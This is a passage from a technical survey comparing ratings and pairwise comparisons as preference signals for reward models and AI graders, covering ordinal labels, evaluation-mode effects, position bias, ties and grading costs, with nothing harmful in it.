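Comparisons can also have more than two levels if trainers keep answers such as "slightly better" instead of reducing them to a win or a loss. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) report in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that the developers of Llama 3 collected four degrees of preference, then treated the two strongest as the same and discarded the other two.

Liu and colleagues instead convert each answer into a number between 0 and 1 and train the reward model to predict it. "A is better" becomes 1, "slightly better" 0.75, a tie 0.5, and so on down to 0. The method assumes that a pair's average label equals the share of people who prefer A, whichever set of answers the graders choose from.

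Suppose 80% of people prefer A. With two possible answers, the label is 1 for 80% of graders and 0 for the rest, which gives a variance of 0.16. If a tie is allowed and scored 0.5, 60% could answer "better" and 40% "about the same", which keeps the average at 0.8 but lowers the variance to 0.06. With five answers it can fall to 0.01. Liu and colleagues prove that, under their assumption, finer labels make a reward model less prone to fitting noise. The gain depends on graders hedging when opinion is divided. If 80% are sure that A is better and 20% are sure that B is, nobody uses the middle answers and the variance remains 0.16.

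Their experiments took the labels from an existing reward model, not from people, so the assumption held by design. A small Llama model trained on two-level labels reached 76.7% accuracy on a separate benchmark. Adding a third level for ties raised this to 80.2%, and using five levels raised it to 81.0%, so most of the gain came from allowing ties. On data similar to the training set, accuracy hardly changed with the number of levels.

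Real graders may not use "slightly better" to mean that 75% of people would prefer A. Liu and colleagues suggest writing that definition into the instructions, but graders would then have to estimate other people's opinions as well as give their own. AI graders may also do worse with more options. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at comparing outputs on one benchmark fell from 74.2% with two possible answers to 73.2% with three and 70.0% with five. They used the probability the model gave each answer, so even the two-option version recorded how strongly it preferred one output.

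## Whether ratings and comparisons measure the same order

The calculations about noise assume that ratings and comparisons reflect the same latent quality, so that enough judgments of either kind would lead to the same order. But graders may value different things when they see one output than when they see two. The two orders would then differ even without noise, and a developer would have to decide which order is right before asking which method is cheaper.

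### Judging options alone and side by side

Psychologists speak of separate evaluation when people judge one option by itself, and of joint evaluation when they see the options together. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students to imagine hiring a programmer for a computer language called KY. One candidate had written 70 KY programs and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Some students saw both candidates, others saw only one, and all of them named a salary. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

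| | 70 programs, grades of 3.0 | 10 programs, grades of 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who saw both | $33,200 | $31,200 |
| Students who saw one | $26,800 | $32,700 |

The $2,000 gap in the first row could be chance, but the change from one row to the other is far too large to be due to chance.

Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that some attributes are harder than others to judge on their own. The students knew that 4.9 out of 5 was excellent, but few could say whether 70 programs was a lot. An attribute like this has little effect when people evaluate each option separately, and more effect when they can compare 70 programs with 10.

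If that is right, telling people what counts as a good value should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with 202 students and two CD players. One held 20 discs, while the other held five but had less distortion (0.003% instead of 0.01%). Students who saw both players offered more for the low-distortion one ($228 against $204). Students who saw only one player offered less for the low-distortion one ($212 against $256). Other students also learned that distortion ranged from 0.002% to 0.012% on the market. They offered more for the low-distortion player whether they saw both players ($222 against $186) or only one ($222 against $177).

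### A dense answer and an accurate one

Take the prompt "How long does sunlight take to reach the Earth?" and two answers:

- Answer A: "About eight minutes."
- Answer B: "Light travels at about 300,000 kilometres per second and the Sun is about 150 million kilometres away, so sunlight takes about 18 minutes to reach the Earth."

A grader who doesn't know the correct time and rates each answer separately might give A a 3 for being bare and B a 5 for explaining itself. Nothing in B looks wrong, and few people would check the division. More ratings from similar graders would only make B's lead look more certain. When a grader sees the answers side by side, the contradiction between them is a reason to check. Dividing the distance by the speed gives 500 seconds, or just over eight minutes, so the grader picks A.

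Comparisons don't always favour accuracy, though. According to the hypothesis, they give more weight to whatever the grader couldn't judge from one output alone, which is sometimes the amount of detail. A summary with six facts may seem thorough until the grader sees one with ten. A grader who already knows the answer is eight minutes would put A first in either format.

The difference between the formats also depends on whether the grader remembers earlier answers. Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate evaluation as two ends of a continuum, because people who judge options one after another remember the earlier ones. Someone who rates 64 answers to the same prompt soon learns what range to expect. An AI grader that rates each answer in a separate call doesn't see the others, so its ratings are purely separate evaluations.

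### The 60% disagreement

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) tested whether ratings and pairwise comparisons of model outputs agree, using responses from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. GPT-3.5 rated single responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, compared pairs of responses to the same prompt. For 500 of the pairs, 13 crowd workers rated the responses and 13 others compared them. Bansal and colleagues combined three people's judgments in each format.

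They then turned the ratings into preferences for the higher-rated response and counted equal ratings as ties. The two formats agreed on a pair only if both favored the same response or both gave a tie. They disagreed on 59.4% of pairs when people were the judges and 58.0% when GPT-3.5 was.

| | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Same result | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% | 29.7% |
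| Tie in the comparisons only | 17.5% | 19.4% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement comes from pairs that tie in one format and have a winner in the other. A tie in the ratings may only mean that the scale was too coarse to separate the two responses. In the comparisons, GPT-3.5's instructions allowed only two answers, and Bansal and colleagues recorded a tie when its choice changed after they swapped the order of the responses. Those ties reflect position bias at least as much as equal quality.

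The share of pairs with opposite winners understates how seriously ratings and comparisons disagree. Among pairs where both formats produced a winner, the winners differed 34% of the time for people and 38% for GPT-3.5, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

But people also disagreed with each other within one format, so the disagreement between formats doesn't show that they measure different things. When a fourth person compared the same responses, their verdict matched the majority of the other three 62.7% of the time, counting half a match when only one side called a tie. Scored the same way, the human ratings and comparisons in the table match 63.1% of the time. The two figures aren't quite equivalent, because the second combines three people's judgments on both sides, which should remove more noise than comparing one person with three. The formats may really differ, but noise and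 differences in taste could explain much of the 60%.

Bansal and colleagues suggest that graders weigh aspects of quality differently in the two formats, especially when two responses are close. Consistent with the point about close responses, people's scores for the two responses differed by 1.28 points on average where the formats produced opposite winners, compared with 1.58 where they produced the same winner.

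The paper's abstract gives a more specific account, in which people rate denser responses higher but prefer accuracy when they compare responses. Two of the paper's examples show the opposite pattern. In one, the task was to use a supplied passage to say what the video game series *Age of Empires* is. One response summarized the passage, and the other copied most of it before breaking off. All three people who compared the responses chose the copy because it contained more information. The people who rated them gave the summary a 5 and the copy a 4 on average, and one complained that the copy showed no attempt to summarize. The evaluability hypothesis can also account for this if people who saw a response alone could easily notice the copying but not the amount of detail. A few examples aren't enough to establish which pattern is more common.

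Bansal and colleagues also collected scores for two responses shown side by side. Those scores disagreed with the single ratings on 58% of 500 pairs, so the results still differed when both formats asked for numbers. The type of question can also matter. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment in which everyone saw the same microwave ovens together. People who had to choose one favoured a cheap model, while those who rated how likely they were to buy each one favoured a more expensive brand.

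With GPT-4, a stronger AI grader, the disagreement was smaller but still 50%, with a margin of about four points.

### Evaluation in the same format as training

The disagreement also appears when people judge trained models. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its comparisons. For each of 553 new prompts, each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca responses, and people judged the chosen responses against those of DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

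When people compared the responses directly, a randomly chosen Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time. Choosing the response with a reward model trained on ratings raised this to 39.2%, and using one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. When people rated the responses instead, the gains were 5.0 points with the ratings-trained model and 4.3 with the comparison-trained model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advantage of training on comparisons was therefore clear only when people compared the responses directly.

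The order did reverse with GPT-3.5 as the evaluator and a different type of reward model. The ratings-trained model led by 47.7% to 42.0% under ratings, while the comparison-trained model led by 47.3% to 43.9% under comparisons. The reversal remained when Bansal and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and trained both reward models with the same formula, so a difference in formula was not the cause. However, GPT-3.5 had also supplied the training data, so each reward model may have learned how GPT-3.5 judges in one format.

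A developer who trains and evaluates in the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement. The 2018 translation experiment avoided this problem by scoring both trained systems against reference translations, and the system trained on ratings scored slightly higher.

### The case that comparing reveals more

The best evidence for comparisons comes from choices where one option is plainly better. Hsee (1998) asked people what they would pay for a set of dinnerware. One set had 24 intact pieces. The other had the same 24, plus seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only one set offered more for the smaller set, and people who saw both offered more for the larger. Since a buyer could throw the broken pieces away, the separate evaluations put the sets in the wrong order.

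Suppose one model answer contains everything in a shorter answer, plus two more correct points and a clumsy sentence. A grader who rates each answer alone can easily notice the clumsy sentence, but may not realize that the shorter answer lacks the two points.

SIPS's *Interpreting studies where the main finding replicates but not the control condition* (2025), a talk at a conference on research methods in psychology, describes a later replication of this finding with 403 people. In all three experiments, people again favored the lesser option when the options were evaluated separately. There was weaker evidence that they favored the better option when the options were evaluated together. It is therefore safer to say that separate judgments can go wrong than that comparing reliably corrects them.

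Ratings may also favor fluent answers over more substantive ones. Hsee and colleagues cite studies in which students rated entertaining lecturers with little to say above duller ones who covered the material in depth. The education researcher Herbert Marsh suggested that students can judge delivery from a single lecture but need a second one for comparison to judge content. He predicted that comparing lectures would make the difference in content clearer, but those studies had not tested this.

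### The case that comparing exaggerates

A difference that people notice only side by side may not matter to someone who gets just one option. In *Distinction Bias*, Hsee and Zhang (2004) offered some students in China a choice between writing about a failure in their lives while eating a 15-gram chocolate and writing about a success while eating a 5-gram one. Of these students, 65% chose the failure and the larger chocolate. Other students got one of the combinations without hearing of the alternative, then rated how they felt from −4 to 4. Those who wrote about a failure averaged −0.71, and those who wrote about a success averaged 2.41.

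The choosers had expected the larger chocolate to add much more pleasure than it did. A second experiment found the same kind of overestimate. Students imagined selling 80, 160 or 240 copies of their own poetry book. Those who saw all the figures together expected their happiness to rise from 3.3 to 8.5 on a nine-point scale, while those who saw only one figure gave answers between 7.1 and 7.9. Anvari and colleagues (2021) repeated two of the paper's experiments in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*. The poetry book experiment replicated, but one about reading pleasant and unpleasant words did not.

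Chatbot users usually see one answer, like the students who got one chocolate. If an answer wins a comparison because it has ten examples instead of eight, training may push the model towards longer answers that its users don't enjoy more. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) similarly criticises comparisons as more likely to show a bias towards longer answers, but it concedes that single scores make subtle differences hard to detect.

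Padding may also affect ratings and comparisons differently. In Weaver and Garcia's *The adding-and-averaging effect in bundles of information*, people tended to average the parts of an option when they judged it alone and to add them up when they compared options. Suppose an answer makes three points worth 9, 9 and 8. Adding two points worth 4 each lowers the average from 8.7 to 6.8 but raises the total from 26 to 34, so the longer answer would get a lower rating and still win the comparison. Which result is better depends on whether the weaker points help the reader or just take up time.

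### What could decide between the two orders

Hsee and colleagues conclude that joint evaluation is probably better for finding the objectively most valuable option. Separate evaluation may be better if the goal is a good experience and people will experience the option alone. For model outputs, the choice depends on whether a difference has consequences that the user can't see. The wrong travel time for sunlight misleads a user who never sees another answer, so that answer should lose the comparison. A slightly warmer tone does little good if nobody notices it without a second answer to compare.

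Judgments in the dinnerware experiment could be checked against the number of usable pieces, and those in the chocolate experiment against how people felt afterwards. The two experiments support opposite formats because they test different goals. Judgments in the crowd tasks, such as those about ages or distances, could be checked against known answers, and comparisons had fewer errors. But each of those tasks concerned only one attribute, so they couldn't show whether comparing shifts weight from one attribute to another.

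Bansal and colleagues measured whether the two formats agreed, but not which was right when they disagreed. One of their examples has an answer that can be checked, the name of Manchester United's leading goalscorer. The correct response was rated 7 and the invented one 1, and everyone who compared the two chose the correct one. This shows that the formats can agree when graders can easily check an error.

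A more informative test would use pairs in which correctness and presentation conflict, such as a terse proof that works and a polished one that fails. Running code or checking proofs would establish which output is correct. For medical or legal answers, specialists could spend hours judging each pair, while the graders get their usual few minutes. The test should also include pairs where the longer output is correct, because otherwise a format that favours short outputs would score best.

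Checking correctness doesn't show which tone or length is better. To find out, a developer could give each user one answer and record whether it solved their problem. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) shows that comparisons can miss this kind of success. A model revised its answers with or without seeing users' feedback. The revisions made without feedback fixed the targeted problem less often, but an AI grader preferred them in most settings. The experiment didn't test whether ratings would have done better.

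Before looking for an outside standard, a developer can check whether the orders differ by more than noise. Two groups of graders rate the same outputs, two other groups compare them, and the developer estimates each output's quality from each group's judgments. Let r(R) be the correlation between the two rating groups' estimates and r(C) the correlation between the two comparison groups'. If both formats measure the same quality and the groups make independent errors, a rating group and a comparison group should correlate at about

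√(r(R) × r(C))

If ratings have a reliability of 0.64 and comparisons have a reliability of 0.81, the expected correlation between them is √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72 when both measure the same order. A correlation near 0.5 in a large sample would mean that the two formats measure partly different things.

The CD player experiment suggests an easy remedy to try first: giving graders the information they lack when they see only one output. This could be a reference answer with the correct time for the question about sunlight, or a list of the facts a thorough summary contains. If ratings and comparisons then produce the same order, the developer can choose between them on cost.

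If ratings and comparisons still order outputs differently, rating first and comparing second can fail even without random errors. For example, in best-of-n selection for a question about how long sunlight takes to reach Earth, graders who don't know the answer would give detailed but wrong responses the top rating. The short, correct response would be left out of the top group and never compared.

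## Tests with AI graders

Several studies have had AI graders judge the same outputs in both formats and checked the results against a separate standard. Which format agreed more closely with the standard varied from test to test. Much of this variation comes from how often the ratings tied and from which qualities counted as good under the standard.

### When scores tie

Landesberg found one of the largest gains for comparisons, using the August 2025 version of GPT-5 as the grader. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of answers, first scoring each answer separately from 0 to 100 and then comparing the two directly, with ties allowed. The last row of the table gives the share of the possible gain that each format achieved, where 0% is picking at random and 100% is always picking the answer with the higher reference score.

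| | Single scores | Direct comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Right when there was a winner | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Right overall, counting a tie as half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Share of the possible gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Comparisons did better than scores mostly because they produced fewer ties. If comparisons had been right on only 75.2% of the pairs they decided, the same rate as the scores, they would still have been right on 74% of all pairs. Fewer ties therefore account for about two-thirds of the improvement. Both formats benefited from 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad.

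GPT-5's main problem was that it tended to give answers to the same prompt the same score. When there were four answers, at least two shared the top score on 99% of prompts. GPT-5 also used only about 20 of the 101 possible scores, but this doesn't explain the weak result. In Landesberg's simulation, rounding exact scores to 20 levels lowered the share of the gain only from 57.6% to 54.9%, and rounding to five levels still left 40.8%.

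In a test on 500 prompts, averaging five scores per answer cut these ties for first place to 29%. But GPT-5's choice was right only slightly more often, 51.4% of the time instead of 48.4%, so the averages broke most ties little better than chance would. Another version, which scored the top two answers again only when their scores were close, was right 51.0% of the time and used 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

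Two newer graders, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash, also did better with comparisons than with scores. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026) tested them on 2,046 descriptions of how a simulated spacecraft's landing attempt continued. The simulation's reward determined which description was better, so the standard didn't depend on anyone's judgment. Counting ties as half right, Flash-Lite was right on 57.1% of pairs when it scored descriptions from 0 to 10 and 65.2% when it compared them. Flash was right on 55.3% and 66.0%, respectively.

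Flash scored less accurately than the weaker model because it gave nearly half of the descriptions either a 0 or a 9, which left half of the pairs tied. Even among the pairs that Flash's scores separated, only about 61% were in the right order. When two descriptions had almost the same reward, every format was close to chance.

### What the standard rewards

Comparisons also seem to work better in *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight graders on responses in 47 language varieties. The graders saw either one response at a time or two together, and gave each response a grade from 1 to 5 for qualities such as fluency and tone. The researchers then worked out a win, loss or tie from the two grades, so the graders never said which response was better.

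Seeing both responses raised every grader's agreement with people's preferences by between 10.5 and 18 percentage points. GPT-4.1 rose from 41.7% to 59.2%, and the reasoning model o3 from 45.1% to 58.7%. Showing one response at a time with three graded examples hardly helped. The individual grades also became more accurate with both responses shown, so the improvement didn't come only from breaking ties. A developer could therefore collect ratings and still get much of the benefit of comparisons by showing outputs together.

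But the standard gave the side-by-side format an advantage, because it came from people who had also seen both responses together. Their grades may partly reflect contrasts that nobody would notice in a single response. Bansal and colleagues found a similar effect in reward models, which tended to do better when the evaluation used the same format as their training.

Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, got the opposite result even though their standard came from human comparisons. Their graders, from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, ordered three sets of American political texts by fear of immigration, negativity towards an opponent, and grandstanding in Congress. For single scores, they used probability-weighted ratings from 1 to 9. For comparisons, they averaged each grader's probabilities over both presentation orders and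 fitted a Bradley-Terry model.

Single scores matched or beat comparisons on all three sets when the instructions included five examples. The table shows the rank correlation between Qwen2.5 72B's order and the human order.

| | Single scores | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of immigration | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Negativity of campaign ads | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Grandstanding | 0.66 | 0.56 |

Ratings did better than comparisons when the graders' scores were weighted by probability. Without weighting, the scores bunched on a few values, and comparisons did better. The texts also varied widely, from calm to terrified or from polite to vicious, which puts comparisons at a disadvantage. Qwen2.5 72B judged individual pairs about equally accurately in both formats (77%, 81% and 67% for the three sets), so comparisons had no accuracy advantage to make up for recording only the winner.

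Some published figures only seem to compare the formats. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with people 86% of the time when it scored Romanian answers for faithfulness and 90% of the time when it compared them for relevance, so the criterion changed along with the format.

### A round robin that did worse

In a smaller best-of-n test, Landesberg's graders chose among four answers to each prompt, using either four single scores or a round robin of six comparisons. This time the single scores did better. The table shows each method's share of the possible gain.

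| Grader | Prompts | Four single scores | Six comparisons | Four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

With each grader, the round robin also used more than twice as many tokens as scoring. Landesberg added the version with four comparisons to match the number of tokens used for scoring. But at the measured number of tokens per comparison, that version would still have used more than scoring, about 60% more with GPT-4.1-mini and 37% more with GPT-5.

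Both graders did better with four comparisons than with all six in a full round robin, although the round robin contains more information. Chance can therefore shift these results by several points, and with so few prompts, the single scores' lead is also uncertain. The round robin also judged each pair in only one order, so position bias may have reduced its accuracy.

On a larger set of 3,741 prompts, GPT-5's comparisons raised the share of the gain from 20.7% to 51.3%, even though almost every prompt was missing some of its six comparisons. On the 40 prompts, GPT-5's single scores alone gave 79.8%, which left comparisons much less room to improve the result.

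### Wrong answers that look good

The results can also reverse when one output is polished but doesn't do what the prompt asked. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested graders on 319 pairs of this kind and on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers with human verdicts. The table shows how often the graders agreed with people.

| Grader | Misleading pairs: scores | Misleading pairs: comparisons | Ordinary pairs: scores | Ordinary pairs: comparisons |
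|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52% | 36% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78% | 68% | 62% | 67% |
| GPT-4 | 83% | 78% | 55% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 86% | 52% | 69% |

GPT-3.5 did worse than chance when comparing misleading pairs, because the polish drew it to the wrong answer. Jeong and colleagues suggest that a grader looking at two outputs pays more attention to obvious contrasts, such as tone, and less to whether each output follows the instructions. In 64 of 100 wrong verdicts, the grader correctly described an answer's flaw in its written explanation and then chose that answer anyway.

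The advantage of ratings over pairwise comparisons on misleading pairs shrank from 16 points with GPT-3.5 to two with GPT-4o, so it may matter less with stronger graders. Pairwise comparisons did better on ordinary pairs, partly because of how Jeong and colleagues calculated the scores. They used probability-weighted scores for the misleading pairs, which rarely tie, but plain scores for the ordinary ones. Tied plain scores counted as wrong whenever people had preferred one answer, which put ratings at a disadvantage.

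*Pairwise or Pointwise?* tested superficial features more directly, with two Llama 3 and two Qwen2.5 graders. A model rewrote the losing answer in each MT-Bench pair to sound more confident, more complicated or more flattering, with instructions not to change the facts. When the graders judged the pairs again, they switched their preference to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time if they compared the two answers, but only 9% of the time if they scored each one separately.

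A grader may also switch rarely because it isn't sensitive to differences of any kind. When two responses were equally good, the same graders gave them equal scores 85% to 93% of the time but called a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons. Equal scores were correct there, but a grader that gives them this often may also miss real differences, as GPT-5 did.

Another part of the experiment avoided this problem because one response was objectively worse. Each prompt had three formatting requirements that a program could check, and one response broke at least one of them. Before any rewriting, the graders usually identified the better response with either format. Rewriting the worse response in a confident tone sharply reduced the accuracy of comparisons, especially when that response broke only one or two requirements, but hardly changed the accuracy of scores.

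One remedy is to have the grader analyse each output alone before comparing them. For Jeong and colleagues, this raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on misleading pairs from 68% to 78%, the same as with scores, but lowered it slightly on ordinary pairs. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, saw the same trade-off with 11 open-weight graders:

| How the grader compares | Misleading pairs | MT-Bench |
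|---|---|---|
| Directly | 61.7% | 74.6% |
| After analysing each output alone | 71.5% | 72.6% |
| With a reference answer from GPT-4o | 74.9% | 76.7% |

A reference answer helped on both kinds of pair, as long as the instructions explained how to use it. The grader could then check each output against the reference instead of only against the other output. These graders were all weaker than GPT-4o, so the reference may also have given them knowledge they lacked.

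### Position bias and the cost of both orders

Suppose an AI grader without position bias would choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, but showing an answer first raises its chance of winning by 15 percentage points. A then wins 75% of the time when it comes first and 45% when it comes second. A developer who always showed A first would overestimate its lead, while one who always showed B first would conclude that B is better. Averaging the results from the two orders gives the original 60%.

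Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost, while judging it once in a random order costs nothing extra. A random order prevents position bias from consistently favouring the same output, but the bias still adds noise to each verdict. If the grader is noisy anyway, the second call is also useful as another judgment. Scoring each output alone avoids position bias.

The developer also needs a rule for pairs where the verdict changes with the order of the answers. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) has the grader, M-Prometheus-14B, score both answers in such a pair separately from 1 to 5. Each of these pairs takes four calls, two to compare the answers and two to score them. That adds up to six answer readings, while scoring the two answers from the start takes two.

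### Verdicts that change when repeated

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, repeating each comparison 50 times. The graders' average scores for the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. Their comparisons still usually produced a winner, but on average 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair disagreed with the majority. On 28% of the tasks, more than a fifth of the verdicts disagreed.

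Most of the instability was therefore in a minority of the pairs. A majority of 11 comparisons matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time on average, and the least stable pairs needed 15. Taking a majority makes the verdict repeatable, but it may still be wrong. A wrong verdict between nearly equal answers does little harm in best-of-n selection, but a reward model trained on a single comparison would treat it as a clear win.

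Yagubyan also reports position bias in GPT-4o-mini, because answer A won the majority on 21 of the 29 tasks. This result is hard to interpret because the presentation order was random. If A means whichever answer came first, then on the eight tasks where GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, it must have picked the same position all 50 times, regardless of which answer was there. If A always means the same answer, GPT-4o-mini may have preferred that answer regardless of its position.

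### Ordering eight answers of 500 tokens

Suppose a developer wants an AI grader to rank eight 500-token answers, and the prompt and grading instructions add 200 tokens to every call. Scoring one answer then takes 700 tokens, and comparing two takes 1,200. A round robin that shows the grader each pair in both orders takes 8 × 7 = 56 comparisons per grader, using the counting method in *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026).

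| Method | Calls | Answers read | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer once | 8 | 8 | 5,600 |
| Score each answer five times | 40 | 40 | 28,000 |
| Merge sort, one order | up to 17 | up to 34 | up to 20,400 |
| Merge sort, both orders | up to 34 | up to 68 | up to 40,800 |
| Round robin, both orders | 56 | 112 | 67,200 |
| Rank all eight together, two orders | 2 | 16 | 8,400 |

The round robin costs 12 times as much as scoring each answer once, while merge sort with one order costs at most 3.6 times as much. Longer instructions narrow the gap. With 2,000 tokens of instructions instead of 200, the round robin would cost 8.4 times as much as scoring, and merge sort 2.6 times as much.

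These figures exclude the tokens the grader writes. If it explains every judgment in 300 tokens, that adds 2,400 tokens to the single scores, up to 5,100 to merge sort with each pair shown in one order, and 16,800 to the round robin. Providers usually charge more for tokens that a model writes than for those it reads, so explanations can make up much of the bill. Repeating every comparison in merge sort 11 times, as Yagubyan's results might suggest for very similar answers, would take up to 187 calls and 224,400 tokens.

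Merge sort also can't detect circular preferences, but a round robin can. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* found such cycles in 10.8% of samples with Llama 3 8B and 7.6% with Llama 3 70B.

Ranking the whole group takes only one call and may be accurate enough. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, this method ordered 64.3% of pairs correctly with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 65.7% with Flash, about the same as direct comparisons. But the descriptions in that test were short, and eight long answers may be harder to keep track of. Position bias can also affect a list as well as a pair, so the table includes a second order.

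### How a high correlation can hide a poor order

A grader's scores can correlate well with reference scores across a whole dataset and still order the answers to each prompt badly. In this example, the grader puts the answers to both prompts in the wrong order:

| Prompt | Answer | True quality | Grader's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 90 | 85 |
| Easy | B | 85 | 90 |
| Hard | C | 30 | 25 |
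| Hard | D | 25 | 30 |

The correlation is still 0.99, because the grader correctly scores the answers to the easy prompt much higher than those to the hard one. But in best-of-n selection, it would pick the worse answer for both prompts.

Landesberg's main data show a milder version of this. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. The overall correlation can be split into a part from prompts and a part from answers to the same prompt:

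overall correlation = √(0.74 × 0.81) × r(between prompts) + √(0.26 × 0.19) × r(within prompts)

The correlation within prompts is 0.27, so the second term contributes only 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47. If GPT-5 had scored answers to the same prompt at random but kept each prompt's average score the same, the overall correlation would still have been about 0.41.

In a pilot with 24 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers written by the same model. Its scores had a correlation of 0.70 with GPT-5.2's overall but only 0.29 within prompts, and its choices achieved 2.2% of the possible gain. The sample is tiny, but developers often use best-of-n selection this way. In a larger test, overall correlation was also higher than within-prompt correlation for all five graders. GPT-5.2 did best, with 0.87 overall and 0.70 within prompts, and Llama 3.3 70B did worst, with 0.31 and 0.23.

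Including obviously bad answers in the test makes a grader look even better. When Landesberg added one to each prompt's set of answers, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its share of the possible gain rose from 21% to 67%, although it was no better at telling similar answers apart. A test for best-of-n selection should therefore use answers that are as similar to each other as those the grader will choose between.

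Poor ordering within prompts matters less when a developer is ranking models, but comparisons may still be more informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026) used AI graders' judgments to predict how well 16 models would do on harder tasks. The graders judged records of how the models had solved tasks, using only tasks that each model had solved correctly. The average squared error was 0.26 with comparisons and 1.01 with single scores, against 1.37 for assuming that every model was as capable as the average earlier one. The improvement over that assumption was statistically clear only for comparisons, and mainly in coding and cybersecurity.

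### Why recalibration cannot repair the order

Recalibration replaces each score with a new value, usually to match human or reference scores more closely. If the rule always gives higher scores higher new values, it can't change their order or break ties. In the example with the easy prompt, B's 90 will therefore stay above A's 85. Corrections for leniency can change the order only when they differ between graders.

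Recalibration can still raise the overall correlation by stretching or compressing parts of the scale, which makes the improvement misleading. When Landesberg applied an increasing rule to the five graders' scores, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the share of the possible gain fell by 0.3 points. The share dropped slightly because the fitted rule can have flat stretches, which turn small differences into ties.

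A rule that also uses other information can change the order without improving it. When Landesberg added the length of each answer, the correlation rose by 38% and the share of the gain by 2.6 points, but among pairs with different scores, the share in the right order fell by 3.7 points. Length broke many ties but was a poor guide to which answer was better. To improve the order reliably, the developer needs new evidence about the answers themselves, such as a direct comparison or a check against a reference answer.
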